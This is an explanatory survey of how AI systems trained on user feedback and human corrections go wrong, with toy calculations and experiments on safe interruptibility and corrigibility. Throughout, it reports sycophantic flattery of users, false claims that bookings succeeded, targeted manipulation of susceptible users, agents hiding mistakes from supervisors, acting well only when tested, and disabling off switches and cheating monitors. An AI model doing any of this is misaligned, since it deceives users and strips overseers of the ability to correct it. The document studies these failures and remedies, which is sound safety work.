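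Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model had 0.6 billion parameters, and its exam score was its average reward, from 0 to 100, on 50 shopping requests it never trained on. The score started at about 13. The table gives the average score after 14 days in the first experiment, where the simulated shopper reacted plainly to the result.

| Who decided what to learn | What the judge used | Exam score |
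|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict | The reaction the simulated user meant to give, never misread | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The model itself, hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | – | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. Those without input from the user averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. Five runs with input from the user continued for a year and ended at an average of 5. Between 17% and 47% of the lessons in self-judged runs failed, which may explain the decline, but among these runs, those with fewer failed lessons did not clearly do better.

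Kongsilp's fifth judge was a separate small model that read only the request and the user's reaction. It never trained during a run, so the learner could not change how it was judged. Kongsilp built three versions of this reader:

| Version | How it learned to read reactions | Simulated shopper | Exam score, day 14 | With the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satisfaction labels from one dataset | Plain | 39.7 | 62.0 |
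| 2 | Labels from a larger model, including hard cases it wrote itself | Realistic | 22.5 | 62.0 |
| 3 | As version 2, but first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict | Realistic | 45.1 | 62.8 |

The realistic shopper could complain politely, settle for a poor result or give up with thanks. In one case, it asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Version 2 gave this the top score, with 92% confidence, so the model learned from the failure as if it were a success.

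One to three such lessons on the first night were enough to ruin a run. Three of the five runs with version 2 dropped to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57. Across all three versions, seven of 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. None of the other 13 collapsed. Because each run had at most six lessons that night, a single failure could make up most of its training.

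Kongsilp also compared the 97 two-week WebShop runs that had learned at least once. Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces little except failures to learn from. Leaving out the runs judged by the true outcome weakens the correlation to −0.61. The first-night comparison is better evidence that bad lessons cause the collapse, since all the runs began at about the same level.

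Keeping failures out of the lessons was not enough either. Four of the five runs with version 3 were at 53–60 after two weeks, close to the runs judged by the true outcome, but fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. They collected about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs judged by the true outcome. This shortage may explain the decline, although runs with version 1 had even fewer lessons and mostly kept their gains for the two weeks they lasted. Kongsilp proposes testing the explanation by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

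The second benchmark, τ²-bench, puts the model in customer service, where success depends on changes to a database that the customer cannot see. Version 3 correctly recognized that the customers were sincerely grateful, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. In three 30-day runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, success over all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

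Before any training, the reader found clear approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of completed ones. Some of these tasks require refusing the customer's request, which may explain the low approval after completed tasks. Such a customer resembles the teacher in Griffith and colleagues' formula who is wrong more often than right.

Learning from the true outcome also lowered the overall score, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The airline results are clearer, as the score fell from 25% to 2% with the reader and rose from 28% to 35% with the true outcome.

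One author ran these experiments, and all the users were programs. Kongsilp designed the realistic shopper, then built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail. Version 3's labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. In the shop, the small models mostly learned to press "Buy Now". They bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after training with the true outcome as judge, while the quality of the purchases hardly changed. A few bad examples may destroy such a simple habit more easily than a broad skill in a large model. All the judges except the true outcome also allowed the model to retry rejected shopping tasks, so they differed from the true outcome in more than their verdicts. The results show how a learning loop can fail, but not how often commercial assistants fail this way.

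### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

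OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this got through testing. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well.

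OpenAI was in a position to know these facts about its own process, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. The company "believes" that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs reward. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

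OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so flattery could raise scores in these tests as well as in training. Like Cursor's tests of Composer, they were therefore not an independent check on the training.

Later reporting supports part of the explanation and complicates the rest. For the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily. After the rollback, OpenAI teams examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

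However, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been sycophantic. The thumbs reward was new in April, so it cannot explain the March version's behaviour. It probably strengthened a tendency that already had other sources.

PCW Plus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that, by OpenAI's own figures, sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. The drop shows that OpenAI could reduce the problem, but not which factor had caused it.

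### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to learn nothing from an unclear reaction. When Kongsilp's second and third readers judged the same recorded reactions, the second mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval, and the third only 1.0%. The third also yielded fewer genuine lessons, because it recognised 59% of plain acceptances and the second 70%. In the example at the start of this section, a stricter program might accept 20% of successes and 1% of failures. This would reduce the share of lessons drawn from failures from 29% to 17%, and the total number of lessons from 84 to 48. Abstaining does not help when an uninformed user gives clear and sincere thanks.

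For those users, a developer can wait until the outcome is known before collecting feedback. Liang and colleagues trained their second shopping chatbot on feedback the simulated customer gave after learning how the purchase turned out. A language model predicted the outcome, so nobody had to wait for a delivery. People rated this chatbot 3.69 immediately, slightly lower than the first chatbot, and 3.71 in hindsight. Its regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% for the first.

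Predicted outcomes will contain errors, but Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to exploit them if the predictions don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Their simulator only had to determine whether a product had a certain feature. The consequences of medical or personal advice are much harder to simulate, and waiting for real consequences would lengthen Cursor's five-hour training cycle to weeks or months. Waiting also doesn't help when people never discover the harm, as with the Claude users who kept their false beliefs.

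An independent check avoids relying on the user's opinion. The program can inspect the database, run the code or test the answer against a known fact. Where the problem is agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r-\lambda A$$

where $A$ is 1 for such an answer and 0 otherwise. In their calculation, the smallest sufficient $\lambda$ just cancels the advantage that training would give to agreement. In the 60–40 example it is 0.41, which keeps the rate of agreement at its original 20% for every value of $\beta$. The difficulty is in detecting $A$. A program has to recognise both that the user is wrong and that the answer endorses the error, often by implication, and training against an imperfect detector encourages the model to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test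 whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

Replacing people with an AI judge can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to suppressing them. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that the risk exists but not how large the problem usually is.

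A developer can also weight each verdict by what the user could know. On retail tasks in τ²-bench, Kongsilp's reader found approval after 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones. If one task in five succeeds, a retail approval means a 68% chance that the task succeeded. With the airline rates, the chance is only 5%. A developer would therefore give some weight to retail approvals and none to airline approvals. These rates come from only 34 approvals, and estimating them requires a sample of tasks whose outcomes someone has checked.

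Dropping the airline verdicts would also leave the model with lessons from only some of its work, and even feedback that is always correct can teach too narrow a skill. When Kongsilp's larger model learned from true outcomes, 72% of its lessons came from airline tasks, and its success on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%.

Weights can correct for unrepresentative users in a similar way. If 10% of users supply half the ratings, each of their ratings can count 0.2 times and everyone else's 1.8 times. This works only if the people in each group who give ratings resemble those who don't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a wider range of raters and balancing the data by whether the user's claim is valid, but they did not train a model on the rebalanced data. Giving each user a personal profile has its own problem, because in their tests on 14 models,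 placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

Reducing flattery can lower the user approval that a company measures. OpenAI now says that behavioural problems can block a release even when A/B tests look good. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the new model was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

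## Agents that learn to avoid the correction instead of the mistake

The April 2025 version of GPT-4o won its users' approval partly by flattering them. Any agent that learns from corrections could do something similar, because it can reduce them in two ways. It can make fewer mistakes, or it can make them where nobody corrects them. The argument that training may favour the second way has three premises and a conclusion:

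1. A correction lowers the agent's training signal.
2. The agent's actions affect whether a correction comes.
3. Training makes an action more likely if it raises the signal.
4. Training can therefore favour actions that prevent the correction, whether or not they prevent the mistake.

Suppose a robot fills glasses while a supervisor watches through a camera that does not cover one end of the counter. The robot earns 1 for each full glass, even if it spills some water, and loses 2 for each correction. At full speed it spills 40% of the time, and the supervisor corrects every spill they see. Pouring carefully prevents spills but takes twice as long, so the robot fills half as many glasses in the same time. It loses 0.1 each time it carries a glass to the hidden end.

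| Behaviour | Reward for glasses | Cost of corrections | Training signal | Signal if every spill counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour fast in view | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pour carefully in view | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pour fast at the hidden end | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Training favours pouring at the hidden end, even though it is the worst of the three options when every spill is counted. The robot only has to pour there a few times by chance and collect more reward to learn this, without any intention to deceive. If the supervisor checked the hidden end at random, they would have to catch more than half of the spills there before careful pouring earned more reward.

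Each premise can fail. HG-DAgger has no reward that a correction could lower, whereas RLIF's reward consists only of penalties for takeovers. If the camera covered the whole counter, the robot could avoid corrections only by not spilling (or by not pouring at all). Some learning algorithms ignore interventions, which breaks the third premise. Even if all three hold, the robot learns to avoid the correction instead of the spill only if it happens to find the hidden end during training and pouring there brings more reward than pouring carefully.

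Hudson (2025) produced this behaviour in a simulated orchard in *Corrigibility Transformation*. An agent earned a reward of 1 for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. When it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, there was a 90% chance that a correction would replace its policy with one that avoids unripe fruit. Agents that could not refuse this correction picked an average of 5.4 ripe fruits, 5.2 unsupervised unripe fruits and 0.3 supervised unripe fruits. They had learned to avoid supervision while still picking unripe fruit. Hudson chose a reward that conflicts with the correction, so the experiment shows that this incentive can lead agents to avoid correction, but doesn't show how often the incentive arises.

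A supervisor's stops can also give an agent too little information about the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a supervisor who stopped a lunar lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the lander learned to stay away from the ground instead of landing. Only one policy avoids all stops if the supervisor stops every action except the best one, but many policies do if the supervisor stops a single dangerous action, and most of those may be useless.

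### Agents that learn to need rescue

The opposite error occurs when the agent gets credit for a rescue. Suppose a robot working alone succeeds in 70% of attempts and takes ten steps. If it stalls, the supervisor takes over and always finishes the job within the same ten steps. With a reward of 1 for finishing and a discount factor of 0.97, the expected return is $0.7\times0.97^{10}\approx0.52$ for working alone and $0.97^{10}\approx0.74$ for stalling. If the robot credits the stall with all the reward that follows, it will learn to stall.

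The designer can penalize the robot for each rescue. In this example, the penalty has to be worth more than 0.22 at the start of the attempt, but if it is far too high, the robot again has a reason to hide its trouble. Q-OIL addresses a related problem with two critics, which keep a bonus for human steps from raising the value of the mistake that led to those steps.

Rewarding an agent for accepting corrections has a similar effect. A well-designed learner should neither avoid corrections nor seek them, but when Hudson gave the orchard agents a large reward for accepting an update, they often passed over a ripe fruit beside them and went for supervised unripe fruit, which triggers an update.

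### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines this requirement. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. Counting one reward per choice, going outside averages 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. The person wanted to keep the robot dry, but the intervention changed the task that the robot learns.

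Orseau and Armstrong's remedy starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the robot's surroundings. In state $s$, the behaviour is

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ is what the robot does while interrupted, such as driving back indoors, and $\theta_t I(s)$ is the probability that it switches to this behaviour once someone has pressed the stop button. The factor $I(s)$ depends on the state, and $\theta_t$ sets an upper limit that can change over time. Both belong to the agent, so they do not describe how often people press the button. The formula has the same form as the one for shared control between a human and an agent, with $\theta_t I(s)$ in place of the gating function.

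A policy is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions during learning, it approaches the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does so depends on the update rule. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, and Sarsa, a standard on-policy one, pull the value of an action towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

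Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent got to take it. Sarsa uses $a_{t+1}$, the action that came next, which may be part of an interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, but half the time an interruption forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and always staying is worth 1.8. With interruptions, moving on is worth less than 1.75, so staying becomes the better choice.

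Sarsa learns the lower value and stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still values moving on at 2, so it keeps entering the second state and gets interrupted. Keeping interruptions from influencing the policy therefore leaves Q-learning with less reward than it could have earned by staying.

"Safe Sarsa" gives Sarsa the same property with a small change: the next action in the target comes from the agent's own policy instead of being the action actually taken. HIL-SERL's critic uses a target of this form. However, the guarantee covers forced actions but not rewards, so RLIF's penalties still teach its learner to avoid takeovers, even though that learner is also off-policy.

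The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a table with a separate value for every action in every state. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions that always succeeded could prevent this, so the probability that an interruption succeeds, $\theta_t$, has to start below 1 and approach it gradually. Under one permitted schedule, $\theta_t=1-1/\log t$, the agent ignores at least 14% of presses of the stop button after 1,000 steps and at least 7% after a million, which few people would accept in an emergency stop.

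Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great learning ability does not by itself imply resistance to interruption. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily gain the property. Scheduled interruptions need a different approach, because a robot that will stop at 2 a.m. every night should prepare by putting down what it is carrying instead of acting as if the stop will never come.

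### When a supervisor overrides the chosen action

A supervisor deciding whether to override an agent may look at more than its current action. For example, they might test its policy in simulation before letting it act for real. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to overrides that depend on the whole policy. It distinguishes two ways an agent can avoid an override. The agent can steer towards situations with less oversight, like the hidden end of the counter, or adopt a policy that does not trigger the override.

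Their worked problem contains both. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and the real one, though 10% of the time it ends up in the task it did not choose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| Task | Complete honestly | Exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0 | 1 |
| Real | 2 | 3 |

Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulated one. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on this problem 100 times each, and each algorithm ended with the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules, ignoring discounting.

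| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Safe Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that was honest in both tasks would average 1.8 by choosing the real one.

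Q-learning and Safe Sarsa do not learn from the override. The record pairs the −3 with aborting, the action the supervisor imposed, so the estimated value of exploiting the real task stays at 3. Ordinary Sarsa makes the same error about its current action, but its estimate for entering the real task includes the abort that followed. It therefore chooses the simulated task, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies try variations of the whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward, which leads them to a policy that behaves well when tested and exploits the flaw otherwise.

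Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms with the worst scores are arguably the safest here, because their behaviour reveals the flaw in the reward every time. They also correct an earlier hypothesis that off-policy methods ignore overrides and on-policy methods do not, since Safe Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them too. Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which quantity it ends up maximising.

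Ignoring overrides is sometimes a mistake. In another small problem, an agent could drink whisky for a minor reward, but many of its moves then became random, which made the goal harder to reach. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because it ignored the random moves, as it would overrides. In a companion problem, it correctly left its off switch alone. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

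Designers can handle both human takeovers and physical slips correctly by choosing which action to log. Q-learning takes the interference into account if the log contains the action the agent chose, but ignores it if the log contains the action that was carried out. A robot's log could therefore store the human's movement during a takeover, but the robot's own command when its gripper slips.

### What Composer learned to avoid

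Cursor found two cases of avoidance while training Composer on users' reactions. In one, the training program originally discarded examples in which a tool call, such as a command to open a file, was invalid. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

They do not explain how this developed, but a policy-gradient update could produce it even though broken calls never earned anything. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer would succeed at a task 20% of the time. A valid attempt averages −0.6. Each update makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely on average, and since probabilities sum to one, broken calls become more likely. On a task with an 80% chance of success, the average is +0.6 and updates have the opposite effect. The broken calls would therefore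 concentrate on the tasks that Composer usually fails.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a valid attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. Orseau and Armstrong had warned in a 2016 footnote that removing interrupted histories from the data was likely to introduce a bias.

In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and code it had not written could not lower that reward. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, nothing pushed Composer back towards editing. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nothing had changed. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but did not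 give the new formula. Cursor's Tab model also earned nothing for making no suggestion, but its designers wanted it to hold back.

### Learning to manipulate users

An agent can also avoid criticism by influencing the people who give it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models.

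In one setting, the assistant tried to book something for the user, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, which involved personal problems, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to do something harmful. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise this minority from their background descriptions and encourage them, while advising everyone else appropriately. The other 98% could not prevent this because their ratings only taught the model how to treat people like themselves. In the 2% case, training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

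Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. They added safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the test scores. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead.

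All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The descriptions of the susceptible users also implied that they were gullible, although the result held without that hint. The study therefore shows what training can do if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common they are.

Meta later saw a milder form of the problem with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages users would give a heart. About one in 1,000 messages received one. The researchers combined the model's score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts each.

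| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The chatbot had learned to create the situations in which users give approval, although this is not manipulation of vulnerable people.

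### Do real users make tricks harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on real use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users notice when the work they need isn't done, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there to get more reward. This is some evidence that simulations encourage cheating, but it does not show that real use prevents it.

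The two Composer cases only partly support the second half. Users could see both tricks, because no edit arrived. But their reactions did not correct the tricks automatically, because the training program threw away the broken calls and the reward function failed to discourage needless questions, so people at Cursor had to change the system. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model *if* the reward truly captures what users want, but when a trick is rewarded, it does not.

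The claim is weakest when users like the trick or cannot see it. Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye, and the researchers found the problem by examining its responses. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophancy increased users' trust.

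*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that if training counts each human approval of an agent's plan as a success, it may favour confident, oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. People would then check plans less carefully, and their approval would be a less reliable sign that a plan is good. Cursor's argument is most convincing for coding failures that users notice within the hour, and much less convincing for hidden bugs or bad advice.

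### Design choices that reduce the incentive

The most direct measure is to penalize the mistake wherever it happens. A supervisor can inspect the hidden end of the counter at random times, and a developer can check an assistant's bookings against the database. These checks take work, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, points out that total oversight can grow even as takeovers become rarer, because people spend more time on audits, labels and approvals.

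Keeping every episode in the training data closes the loophole that Composer exploited. It also adds noise, since server faults cause some tool calls to fail and some interruptions have nothing to do with the robot. A developer who penalises all of them will sometimes penalise good behaviour.

An algorithm that ignores interruptions gives the agent no reason to avoid them, but it also loses the information that RLIF takes from their timing. The agent then needs another way to learn what went wrong, such as a task reward that penalizes the spill.

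Pronovost and colleagues keep the penalty for interventions but limit how far it can change the policy. Their method, RIFT, starts from an existing policy $\pi_0$, usually one trained on demonstrations, and maximises the discounted sum of

$$-\phi(s,a)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is the chance of an intervention, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from the old one, and $\omega$ sets the strength of that second penalty. Hovering forever avoids interventions but differs greatly from a policy that tries to land, so the lander learned to land. The method worked about equally well over a tenfold range of $\omega$ or more.

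RIFT's results depend on what the starting policy has already learned. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained only on interventions, that policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. All their supervisors were simulated.

Developers can also prevent the agent from tampering with its controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends running shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. This limits what the agent can do but does not change what its training rewards. Blocking one way around a correction can make an agent more likely to use another. In another of Hudson's simulated tasks, agents that could not refuse a shutdown request learned to press a button that prevented such requests. They pressed it in 62.5% of runs, and in 80% when another shutdown mechanism was already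 off.

Hudson's own method tries to remove the incentive itself. During training, the agent can refuse a correction at no cost, so it gains nothing by spending effort to prevent one. The method then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

$$R_C(s,a)=Q(s,a,\text{refuse})+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{accept}]$$

Suppose walking straight to the goal while refusing to stop is worth 10, and a detour to disable the stop is worth 8. With a bonus of 1, walking straight and accepting a stop earns 11, while the detour earns at most 9, so the agent takes the direct route and stops if someone asks. In the shutdown task, the trained agents accepted a shutdown in 89–92% of runs, close to the 90% chance of a request.

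Hudson's construction rewards one action at a time, so the agent has no discounted sum of future rewards to protect. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that if an agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward, no choice of that reward can guarantee five standard requirements for accepting correction in every case. The proof does not cover a discount factor of 0, which Hudson's construction uses. The construction moves the long-term planning into the prediction $Q$.

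The method gives up some simplicity and some safety during training. The agent must accurately predict what would happen if it refused a correction, so it needs experience of refusing, which developers would have to provide somewhere harmless. Blocking corrections must also take at least a little effort, or the agent has no reason to prefer allowing them.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in the prompt, without any training. The models faced coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. They disabled the monitor in 73% of cases when told simply to pass the tests, but in only 1% when given the new goal. With the new goal, they still cheated about 92% of the time, but they almost always left the monitor running, so it could catch them.
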